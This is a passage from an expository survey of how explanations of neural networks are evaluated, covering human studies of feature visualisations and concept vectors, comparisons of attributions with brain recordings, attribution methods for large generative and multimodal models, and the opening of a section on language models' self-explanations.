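Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared real photographs with feature visualisations in a study of 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 online workers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time when the example images were real photographs. Feature visualisations did worse in every network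 they were tested on. Larger networks and more training data didn't make units easier to understand.

The task was also as easy as possible, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply with real examples and almost to chance with feature visualisations. People had learned what a unit responds to most strongly, but little about how it responds to more ordinary images.

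A later control suggests that even the 80% was too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carried almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out a photograph that looked like the least activating images. Measured from these baselines, the transformer had the higher score, by 27 points to 23, although its original score was lower (80% against 83%).

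The same paper introduced tests that people can't answer by ruling out options. Participants studied a feature through a visualisation, nine real photographs and their heatmaps, then clicked where it would appear in a new photograph or described it in words. The researchers analysed answers from 377 people about six vision transformers. Scores on the clicking test ranged from 71 to 86, where chance is 50. People felt most confident describing features from the DINOv2 network, which had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. Since everybody saw all three displays together, the study can't show which of them helped.

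Feature visualisations have improved since 2023. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 participants described images from a new method and from MACO, the method that Colin and colleagues used. Their descriptions of the new images were closer to the right answer, with median similarity higher by more than 0.2. Because this result compares two kinds of synthetic image, it doesn't show whether the new images are better than real photographs, which remain the benchmark.

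### When the familiar concept isn't the model's

The main objection to fitting explanations to human thinking is that the model may not work that way. An explanation in familiar terms could then be plausible but false, like the lender's letter about debt. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win a person's trust. Such an explanation would not help anyone who wants to find a fault or contest a decision.

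Concept vectors are open to this objection because the method always produces a vector, even from two sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time. They reject a concept if its TCAV scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had seemed important for zebras in one layer.

A stable vector can still represent the wrong thing. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, the vector may partly represent grass, and repeating the training won't reveal that. When Kim and colleagues learned a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. A high score for "chief executive" might therefore reflect suits. Training with "striped" pictures against "dotted" and "meshed" ones, instead of random ones, removes some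 of what the sets have in common from the vector.

A stronger check uses a network whose reasoning is partly known. Kim and colleagues trained networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been relying on the picture. TCAV scores closely followed this result. When 50 online workers looked at heatmaps for some of the same networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. No participants saw the TCAV scores, so the experiment shows that the heatmaps failed to convey the answer, but it doesn't show that people would have understood the concepts better.

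For an ordinary network, researchers can change the concept in the input. They could edit only the stripes out of zebra photographs and check whether the zebra score falls, as the explanation implies. As a control, they would make an equally large edit that leaves the stripes intact, because any edit makes a photograph less familiar to the network. If removing the stripes doesn't lower the score more than the control edit does, the explanation is probably wrong. If it does lower the score more, and people still find the explanation odd, the model and the people probably reason differently, and a more familiar explanation would only hide that difference.

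Kim and colleagues found a probable case of such a difference in a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the model was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The explanation didn't match medical practice, but it did match the model's frequent mistake of grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the result wanted to make the model give those aneurysms less weight.

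## Can brain data show that an explanation is a good one?

Researchers could compare an explanation with recordings of brain activity instead of asking people about it. *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* (Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko, 2022) suggests this because attribution methods give conflicting results and there is usually no right answer to check them against. The paper argues that, other things being equal, a method is more promising if its results match what drives behaviour and brain activity in people and other primates. It reasons that the brain is robust and generalises well, and that the best models increasingly make the same mistakes as people, but it does not claim that AI should copy the brain.

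They also distinguished two meanings of "interpretable", and a model can fit one without fitting the other. AI researchers want to know how each part of a model contributes to its output, while neuroscientists want the parts to correspond to something they study, such as a brain area, recurrence (signals that loop back through a network) or top-down feedback (signals from later stages of processing to earlier ones).

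*XAI2Brain* (2026), a perspective article, proposes explanations that connect a model's internal workings with human understanding and "neuroscience-inspired abstractions". These describe what part of the brain does without describing every cell. Examples include recurrence, top-down feedback and attention (selecting some information for further processing). The article compares heatmaps to attention because both pick out parts of the input, but it warns that such similarities are functional, so a model and a brain may do similar jobs in different ways. It presents a framework and a research plan but no experiment, so it gives no evidence that explanations built on these abstractions are better.

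### Two ways to compare a model with a brain

In linear prediction, people hear a story or watch videos in a scanner, and the model receives the same material. The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity from changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. For each voxel, researchers fit a weighted sum of numbers taken from the model, which can be activations or attributions:

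predicted activity = w₁ × (number 1) + w₂ × (number 2) + …

Researchers choose the weights using part of the recording and test them on the rest. The brain score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, often from how closely different people's brain activity agrees. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.30, a score of 0.18 is 60% of the ceiling but accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the signal (0.18² = 0.032).

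Representational similarity analysis compares how the brain and the model distinguish between stimuli. Suppose a person and a model both see a husky, a wolf and a car, with these invented responses:

| Picture | Three voxels | Four model units |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Wolf | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Car | 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The dissimilarity of two pictures is 1 minus the correlation between the responses to them. In the brain, the responses to the husky and the wolf have a correlation of 0.5, so their dissimilarity is 0.5. The responses to the husky and the car run in exactly opposite directions, with a correlation of −1, so their dissimilarity is 2. Researchers usually arrange these values in a square table, the dissimilarity matrix. With three pictures, it contains only three different pairs:

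| Pair | Brain | Model | Snow detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Husky and car | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wolf and car | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation with the brain column | | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The last column shows the results for a program that detects only snow, when the husky and the wolf are standing in snow and the car isn't. The program matches the brain better than the model does, although it can't tell a husky from a wolf. Testing more pictures, including huskies on grass, would show that it detects only snow. A brain score can only rule out alternatives that the stimuli can distinguish.

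### From a brain score to a good explanation

Several further assumptions are necessary to conclude from a high brain score that an explanation is good:

1. The score reflects how the brain processes the input, and not something simpler, such as how fast the speaker is talking.
2. A high score means that the model and the brain process the input in similar ways.
3. What resembles human processing is also what drives the model's output.
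4. People find an explanation easier to understand or use if it resembles their own brain activity.

A researcher needs assumptions 1 to 3 to conclude that the explanation is faithful, and assumptions 1, 2 and 4 to conclude that it helps people.

### Word attributions and people listening to stories

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025, since revised) used attributions to predict brain activity, recorded with fMRI while 147 people listened to stories. Three language models, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2, each received ten words of a story at a time, and four attribution methods scored how much each word contributed to predicting the next word. The window then moved along by one word, so every word collected ten scores, one for each position in the window. A linear model used these ten scores to predict brain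 activity.

The attributions predicted activity in many language-related areas on both sides of the brain. The match was closest in early auditory regions, where it reached about 60% of the noise ceiling. These regions respond strongly to the sound of speech, so the match might have had little to do with the words. Rahimi and colleagues therefore made a second set of predictors from the frequencies in the recording, its loudness and the number of words per brain image. They then calculated

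unique contribution = variation explained by sound, word rate and attributions − variation explained by sound and word rate alone

The result was significantly above zero in auditory regions and some higher-level regions. The attributions therefore contained information about brain activity that these simple measures lacked, which supports assumption 1.

Another of their results shows how easily a match with brain data can come from timing. When they calculated attributions for each layer of the models separately, the last layer's scores went almost entirely to the most recent word, whatever it was, so they were little more than a count of words per brain image. Yet the last layer was the best match for a large share of voxels in every region. The researchers did not repeat the sound and word-rate control for individual layers.

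*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in earlier comparisons between brains and language models. On the recordings they examined, word rate and word position in the text predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did. These simple measures fully accounted for the success of untrained models. Some influential studies had also split recordings at random into moments for fitting and moments for testing. *Open reviews* (2025) explains that nearby moments in a recording resemble each other, so the test data were not really new. Hadidi and colleagues add that many studies avoid these mistakes.

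Rahimi and colleagues propose brain alignment as outside evidence about what an attribution method captures, "not as a standalone metric of explanation quality." In their study, two gradient methods matched brain activity better than Integrated Gradients or erasure (the equivalent of occlusion for words). But the study did not measure fidelity, so we can't tell whether the gradient methods describe the models more accurately.

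### Different models with the same score

Assumption 2 fails if models that work in different ways can match the brain equally well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching about 1,100 short clips. For most brain regions, several models were statistically about as good as the best one, although they differed in design, training data and training goal. With linear prediction, the best models matched a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

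The researchers then used a stricter test, which checked whether a model of one brain region matched the other regions only as closely as it should. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, responds to simple features such as edges, so a good model of V1 shouldn't match areas that process complex objects as well as it matches V1. To find each region's typical pattern of matches, the researchers compared that region in one person's brain with every visual region in another's. These patterns were consistent between people, but no model reproduced them as well as another human brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the best overall brain scores but reproduced the patterns poorly for most regions.

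Höfling and colleagues conclude that ordinary brain scores may be enough to identify a useful tool for predicting brain activity. Researchers need stronger evidence to claim that a model computes as the brain does. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* explains that successful prediction doesn't prove a resemblance, because a different kind of model might also succeed. Failure to predict does count against a model, since one that closely resembled the brain would predict its activity.

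Brain scores also don't reflect some differences between models that people can easily notice. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that a model treats as nearly the same as a natural one. People can recognise some models' metamers much better than others'. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* reports that standard brain benchmarks captured little of this variation.

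### Brain-like parts that the model hardly needs

Assumption 3 connects brain data to fidelity. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on parts of language models. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, which here is B. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers gave 17 language models similar puzzles, with words or symbols in place of icons.

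They examined the models' attention heads, small components that pass information from one position in a text to another. One of the larger models has 5,120 of them. Each head got two scores:

- The brain score came from representational similarity analysis. There were eight kinds of pattern and therefore 28 pairs. The researchers compared how strongly a head's output and the EEG from the front of the scalp distinguished the two patterns in each pair.
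- The causal score measured the head's effect on the answer. The researchers scrambled the pattern in a prompt, inserted the head's output from intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The two scores were practically unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017 across the models. The researchers then removed heads from the highest-scoring down and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. They also ranked heads by how well each represented the abstract pattern across languages and formats.

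| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Largest causal effect | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most similar to the EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Brain-like heads had some relevance to the task, because removing them did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. But the brain score was a poor way to find the heads that the task depended on most.

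The eye-tracking result is even more relevant to heatmaps. Some attention heads gave most weight to the odd symbol in a pattern, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, these heads' attention resembled where people looked, with an average correlation of 0.37. But removing them reduced accuracy less, on average, than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5% when the researchers removed 800 of these heads, but typically to below 50% when they removed 800 random ones. A heatmap made from these heads would resemble where people looked, but it would show little about what the model needed to find the answer.

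The study has limits that could hide a stronger relationship. It used a single EEG pattern averaged over the participants, and noise in that pattern would push the correlation towards zero. The EEG may reflect how people inspected the icons as well as how they solved the puzzle. Some heads may seem unimportant only because other heads can perform the same function. The similarity to human gaze is also hard to interpret, because it appeared mostly in the five of the eight patterns where the odd symbol was the right answer.

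Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, provide evidence on the other side. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to predict text well while making their activations uninformative about the brain activity of people reading the same text. Control versions had the same training, but with the brain images shuffled. The brain-misaligned models did worse overall than the controls across more than 200 language tests, although the GPT-2 results were borderline on one set of recordings and inconsistent on the other.

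This suggests that models use some of the information that also predicts brain activity. Pinier and colleagues point out that the result is consistent with the finding about attention heads, because changing a whole model through training is different from ranking its parts by their similarity to one EEG pattern. But the result doesn't help anyone choose between two explanations, since both might describe a model that contains brain-relevant information even if only one correctly shows what produced a particular output.

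### Testing heatmaps on people and monkeys

Kar and Kornblith later helped to test attributions directly against primate vision. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) hid all but the pixels that an attribution ranked highest. They showed people each masked picture for a tenth of a second and asked which of two objects it contained. If the attribution marks what people normally use, people should mostly get a masked picture wrong only when they also get the whole picture wrong.

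Comparing which pictures people find difficult is a better test of their strategy than accuracy alone. People recognised 93% of the pictures when they saw the whole object without its background. But how difficult they found each picture correlated only weakly (0.38) with how difficult they found the full version.

The team first compared 12 attribution methods on 11 image networks. The best was a gradient method similar to SmoothGrad, and the worst was deconvolution, an older method that works backwards from a network's activity to the image. Their average scores were close, at 0.73 and 0.66. The team then used the best method on the network that behaved most like people, and tested 56 participants on 40 masked pictures. With only 5% of the pixels visible, participants recognised 84% of the objects.

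Two macaques did the same task with full pictures while electrodes recorded neurons in an area involved in recognising objects. The researchers compared the results with a network's performance on masked pictures. The better attribution method gave a closer match than deconvolution, both to the monkeys' choices and to what a program could decode from their neurons. The p-values were just under 0.02, but the tests treated the six levels of masking as independent observations even though all six used the same 40 pictures. For the corresponding comparison with people, the paper reports a p-value of 0.009, but its test statistic implies a p-value of at least about 0.06.

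Even with stronger statistics, this would not test fidelity. For the classifier that relied on snow, a faithful heatmap would leave only snow visible, so nobody would recognise the husky and the explanation would fail. Muzellec and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing networks that behave like people, which makes sense because their main purpose is to study human vision. That choice is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model has learned something people would never use.

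The comparison between networks doesn't establish fidelity either. A method succeeded if, when it produced similar maps for two networks, the networks also behaved alike on its masked pictures. A method that only outlined edges would produce identical maps for any two networks, whatever they had learned.

### True, human-like and helpful

"This explanation is brain-aligned" can suggest three different claims: that the explanation is true of the model, that it resembles human processing, and that it helps a person. The animal classifiers from earlier experiments show how these can come apart:

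| Explanation | True of the model? | Like human processing? | Helps people predict the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the snow, and the classifier uses the snow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marks the husky's face, but the classifier uses the snow | No | Yes | No |
| Marks a fox's ears, and the classifier uses their exact shape | Yes | Probably | Not much |

Each claim needs its own test, and brain recordings are direct evidence only about the resemblance to human processing. A neuroscientist may be interested only in that resemblance. *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2025) uses vision networks to show which parts of a picture matter when people compare it with others, so its heatmaps explain human judgements rather than a network's decision.

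None of these studies tested assumption 4, that people can use an explanation more easily if it resembles their brain activity. The results on word attributions give some reason to doubt it. The match was closest in early auditory regions, whose activity people can't consciously inspect, and it relied on ten numbers per word, which people wouldn't want to read. A loan officer's brain may contain nothing like the loan model's 20-point postcode penalty, but an attribution can still report that penalty correctly and help the applicant.

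Rahimi and colleagues suggest testing whether attribution methods with higher brain alignment are also more faithful. With their four methods, that comparison would have only four data points per model. Researchers could instead damage one accurate attribution by known amounts, as Baer and colleagues did with their charts, and check whether its brain alignment falls along with people's ability to predict the model.

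## Why do attributions fall short for large generative and multimodal models?

Most of the attributions described so far explain one number, such as a loan score or the probability of "husky". A large language model writes whole paragraphs, and many models now accept images or sound as well as text. Researchers call each kind of input or output a modality. Attribution methods produce far more numbers for these models, and it is less clear what those numbers explain.

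### Choosing what to explain in a long response

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A 300-token response therefore has 300 probabilities, one for each token the model chose, and a researcher has to decide which of them to explain.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, combine them into one score. They keep the model's response fixed and add up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

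F = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, p₂ that of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on. The researchers then replace the words they want to explain with a marker that normally ends a text, and calculate F again. Their method, DeltaTrace, divides the difference between the two values of F among the replaced words. Words that made the response more likely get positive numbers, and those that made it less likely get negative ones.

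Suppose a lending assistant writes "Refuse: high debt", and the three words have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. If hiding one sentence of the application lowers the probability of "Refuse" to 0.4, F, the sum of the log probabilities, falls by log 0.8 − log 0.4 = 0.69. F would fall by the same amount if the probability of "high" dropped from 0.5 to 0.25, but that might affect only the wording. In a response of 300 tokens, the decision may be a single token, so much of the change in F can come from changes in style.

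Keeping the response fixed also means that F can fall when only the wording would change. Without the hidden sentence, the assistant might write "Decline, because of the debt", which has the same meaning, but F falls because the original words are now less likely. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes a new text from part of the prompt, and a second language model judges whether that text supports the original sentence. The highlighted part of the prompt should be enough to produce a supporting text, and the rest of the prompt should not. However, a model can often write something plausible from memory after the evidence is removed.

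### Generated text becomes an input

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a fact in the prompt can affect the answer indirectly. Suppose the assistant writes "The debt is high" and then "Refuse". In this invented case, an attribution method assigns 0.05 of the influence on "Refuse" directly to the debt figure in the application, 0.15 to the instruction to assess it, and 0.80 to the sentence "The debt is high". It assigns 0.90 of the influence on that sentence to the debt figure and 0.10 to the instruction.

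debt figure: 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.77

instruction: 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.23

The debt mattered more than the instruction when the indirect path is included, but counting only direct influence would make the instruction seem three times as important as the debt.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add up all such paths. On four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this improved the fidelity of existing methods by up to 40% on average. They set negative influences to zero, because positive and negative values would become unstable as they multiplied along the paths. A fact that counted against the refusal would therefore get no score.

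Indirect influence matters for images too. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph in which an officer's cap was important evidence. Its method, VTRACE, divides the photograph into 176 patches. The cap ranked 164th by direct influence, 51st by the strongest path through the model's written reasoning, and 2nd when every path was added up. The researchers chose this example, but average scores on six benchmarks also support including indirect paths. Without those paths, the insertion score fell from 0.610 to 0.470 and the deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.273.

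Computers can calculate all this fairly easily. VTRACE typically took about a quarter of a second to trace a whole response, although at around 3,000 tokens it needed 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87 for an older method. The result is harder to read, because a sequence of 3,000 tokens contains about 4.5 million pairs of an earlier and a later token, each with its own number. Any display a person could use has to leave out nearly all of them.

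### Images that take shape over many steps

Diffusion models, which generate images from text, start with random noise and remove a little of it at a time, often over dozens of steps. Each step begins with the result of the one before, so a word could affect the layout of the picture early on and the texture of a surface later. Researchers can delete a word and keep the starting noise the same, but any difference in the first step changes the input to every later step, so they may end up comparing two quite different pictures. The output also has no obvious single score to explain, since a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers.

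*Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes DAAM, a method that maps each word of a prompt to the parts of the image it influenced. These maps can reveal that a model has entangled an object with its description, so that an adjective affects more of the picture than it should. But one map per word can't show at which step of generating the image the word mattered. DAAM also relies on attention scores, which record how strongly one part of a model draws on another. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, warns that these scores show where information flows, not what decides the output. For example, a model may attend strongly to part of an image yet give the same answer when that part is hidden.

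### Two models with identical scores

With two modalities, an attribution can also fail to show whether the inputs work together. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each take an image and a caption and output 1 or 0. Model A outputs 1 only if both inputs are present, while Model B outputs 1 if at least one is.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Image only | 0 | 1 |
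| Caption only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of the image is its average effect over the two possible orders. If the image comes first, it adds 0 to model A's output and 1 to model B's. If it comes after the caption, it adds 1 to A's and 0 to B's. The average is 0.5 for both models, and by the same reasoning the caption gets 0.5 in both. Yet removing the image changes model A's output from 1 to 0 and leaves model B's at 1. A user who saw only these scores couldn't tell which would happen.

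An interaction score separates the two models:

interaction = output with both − output with image only − output with caption only + output with neither

The score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for model A and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for model B. A positive score means the inputs have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative score means their effects overlap.

Real models can behave like model A or model B. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten vision-language models two inputs together and then each input alone. One task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. In 38% of cases, neither input alone reproduced the joint answer, as in model A. Some of these cases may be trivial, because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a different answer. Another task was to say whether a mathematical function,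 shown as both text and a picture, was even or odd. Either input alone reproduced the joint answer in 81% of these cases, as in model B.

VTRACE uses Shapley values to set how much weight the image gets as a whole. Yuan and colleagues added this step because existing methods tended to rank images very low. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a photograph, two of those methods ranked no part of the image among the ten most important inputs, but included answer letters and punctuation. The methods may have been wrong, or the model may have relied mostly on the text. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) found that such models' predictions depended heavily on text.

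To set the weight, VTRACE measures how far the response's log-probability falls without the image, without the text and without both. If D stands for each fall, then

image's share = ½ × (D without image + D without both − D without text)

This gives 0.5 for both model A and model B, so VTRACE has the same ambiguity. The same three measurements would also give the interaction score, as D without image + D without text − D without both. Yuan and colleagues could report it without running the model again.

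### What a multimodal explanation should do

Agarwal argues that researchers should stop explaining each modality separately. In Agarwal's main example, a model reads a patient's notes and a chest X-ray and diagnoses pneumonia. One method highlights the lungs and another highlights words in the notes, so a doctor would assume that the model had used both. In fact it relied on the phrase "common cold" and ignored the X-ray. To detect this, Agarwal defines the model's dependence on modality m as

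Δf(m) = |f(x) − f(x without m)|

where "without m" means replacing that input with something neutral, such as a blank image. For the pneumonia model, the dependence on the X-ray would be close to 0.

Agarwal proposes three requirements for a good multimodal explanation:

- Modality influence. If removing a modality changes the output a lot, the explanation for that modality has to change as well.
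- Synergistic faithfulness. For each modality, the highlighted parts should be enough to preserve the output, and removing them should change it substantially.
- Unified stability. A small change that doesn't affect the meaning of an input should barely affect the explanation, including the explanation for the other modalities.

An example shows why the third is necessary. After a slight change to a photograph, a model gave exactly the same caption about a white dog and a bicycle, but the concept "memes" now scored higher than "puppy" in the explanation.

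The first two requirements need some repair. Agarwal writes the first as

change in explanation ≥ α × Δf(m) − β

where α and β are constants. This sets only a minimum. If the model ignores the X-ray, Δf is 0 and the explanation may still change by any amount, so a misleading heatmap over the lungs would pass. Agarwal's text says that the explanation should hardly change in this case, but the formula doesn't require it.

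Removing only the image or only the caption doesn't change model B's output, so the formula gives a dependence of 0 on each. Removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. A test has to include removing inputs together, or the result will be that model B depends on nothing. No explanation of model B can satisfy the second requirement either, because removing the highlighted parts of one input never changes the output.

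### Answering image questions from text alone

The pneumonia model is hypothetical, but real models can also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that was probably luck, since a model that scores 80% with images would keep almost a third of its accuracy by guessing among four possible answers.

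The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, so the questions evidently contained clues to their answers.

These results mean that a correct answer to a question about an image is weak evidence that the model used the image, and that a heatmap over the right region could easily be plausible but false. They don't prove that a model ignores an image when it has one, because the question and the image may contain the same information, as with model B.

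### How well attributions do on large models

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a test in which they knew roughly where the right evidence was. They asked six open models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, and kept a case only if it met three conditions:

1. The model answered correctly.
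2. Its answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the region that experts had marked.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor altered the rest of the image.

They then compared the experts' region with the regions highlighted by 11 attribution methods. The overlap score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. With standard settings, the average overlap was 13% for Integrated Gradients and 20% for occlusion. Both reached about 26% after the researchers tuned how much of each heatmap to count. One attention method highlighted nearly all of the experts' region, but it also highlighted so much else that, on one data set, 92% of the highlighted area lay outside that region.

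Low overlap doesn't always mean that a heatmap is wrong, because the model may have used only part of the marked region. The test is also very selective, and for one model only 2.3% of cases met its conditions. The excluded cases include the model's mistakes and the answers it got right for the wrong reasons, which are the cases where a doctor would most need an explanation.

Results for one model may not carry over to another. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) tested an older heatmap method by removing the 10% of the image that the method ranked highest and recalculating the probability of a word in the response. The word's log-probability fell by an average of 0.871 in one small model and 0.164 in another, so the word typically kept about 42% of its original probability in the first and 85% in the second. The heatmap may have been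 worse for the second model, or that model may have depended less on any one part of the image.

Liang and colleagues tested whether attributions could find facts planted in a long passage of text. When Qwen3-8B, an open language model, had to retrieve two facts, the 10% of tokens that the attribution method DeltaTrace ranked highest contained 67% of the planted text, compared with 46% for an earlier method, FlashTrace. With eight facts, the figures fell to 14% and 8%, perhaps partly because more text had to fit into the same 10%.

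DeltaTrace also had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks. That result is less convincing because the deletion test replaced words with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses in its own calculations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests making such tests less artificial by training models on masked text, so that inputs with missing words resemble their training data.

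### Fewer, larger units

Scoring sentences or regions instead of tokens or pixels makes an attribution short enough to read. DeltaTrace's token scores can be added up for each sentence, but if one word contributes +3 and another −3, the sentence gets 0 and looks irrelevant. Liang and colleagues therefore counted only the positive scores when they ranked sentences for 48 questions that required several facts. The top-ranked sentences, which made up 30% of the text, included every necessary fact for 85% of the questions, compared with 88% for an older method. The experiments didn't involve people, so they don't show whether anyone could use the highlighted sentences to predict the model's behavior or catch its mistakes.

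Xiong and colleagues propose a similar remedy for X-rays. Their method, MedFocus, outlines 11 parts of the chest, such as the left lung, and blacks out each part and some combinations of parts. It then reports the part or combination whose removal most reduces the probability of the original response. Its average overlap with the experts' regions was 38%, well above the tuned heatmaps. MedFocus also gives its answer as a name doctors already use, which is an advantage over a heatmap. However, the comparison was with boxes that experts had drawn, and no doctor used MedFocus to make a decision.

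A single interaction score for the whole image and the whole text is easy to read, but it doesn't show which parts worked together. Scoring each pair of parts would show this, but an image of 176 patches and a question of 20 words have 3,520 possible pairs. Agarwal cites early methods that calculate interactions as proof that multimodal explanations are feasible, but reports no test with users. Agarwal asks researchers to find out which forms of explanation doctors and others can understand.

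### A dictionary of concepts

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, look for concepts inside the model. Their method, CoX-LMM, doesn't need a user to suggest the concepts, as concept activation vectors do. For a word such as "dog", it works in three steps:

1. Collect images for which the model writes "dog" in its caption, and record the numbers that represent the word inside the model each time. These form the columns of a table Z.
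2. Find 20 patterns, U, and a table of amounts, V, such that Z ≈ U × V. The amounts can't be negative, and the method favours solutions in which most of them are 0.
3. Illustrate each pattern with the five images that contain most of it and with the words the model associates with it.

The patterns for "dog" included hot dogs, black dogs, long hair, puppies, and a cat and dog together. A photograph of a small, long-haired dog might then break down mostly into "puppy" and "long hair", which is far easier to read than thousands of numbers.

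The researchers checked the words with CLIPScore, another model's estimate of how well a text matches an image. For test images of dogs, CoX-LMM's words for the strongest concept scored 0.610, compared with 0.519 for random words and 0.783 for captions written by people. A much simpler method scored 0.546 for dogs but beat CoX-LMM for buses, by 0.667 to 0.634. However, its concepts overlapped much more, and for "dog", two concepts shared 37% of their words on average, compared with 9% for CoX-LMM.

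These scores show that the concepts tend to match the pictures, but not that they affect what the model writes. Parekh and colleagues say that explaining outputs would require another method to estimate each concept's importance. The main experiments relied on automatic scores, so it is also unknown whether the dictionary would help people understand the model better.

### The missing tests with people

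*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024. It found that researchers mostly used attention-based methods to explain multimodal models, evaluated the explanations inconsistently, and rarely considered how people take in different modalities.

Some evidence from people is encouraging. Dang and colleagues describe a study by Alipour and colleagues in which explanations that combined modalities improved users' accuracy and understanding when a model answered questions about images. The benefit was greatest when the model's answer was wrong, which is when other kinds of explanation have often led people to accept bad advice. The experiment would be worth repeating with a current model, a placebo explanation and a group that sees only the answer.

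Blind people can't use a heatmap. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) points out that they use vision-language models to find out what is in front of them, and that people who can't see the image are especially likely to rely too much on an explanation. Blind users need explanations in words, which most systems get from the model itself.

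## Do a language model's own explanations help people predict it?

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences instead of a heatmap or list of numbers. These self-explanations are easy to read and can state a general rule, so they might help people predict what the model will do in other cases. But the model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, and they can sound right even when they have nothing to do with how it produced the answer.

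A model can explain its answer before or after giving it. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes its reasoning first, and this text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the input. If a lending assistant writes "The debt is high, so refuse", researchers can change "high" to "low" and check whether the assistant now approves the loan. In a post-hoc justification, the model answers first and then gives reasons. If it writes "Refuse, because the debt is high", the explanation can't have affected the refusal, although it may still accurately describe what did. Reasoning written first therefore seems more likely to be faithful, but it may not be, because the model might have given the same answer whatever it wrote beforehand.

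### Precision and generality

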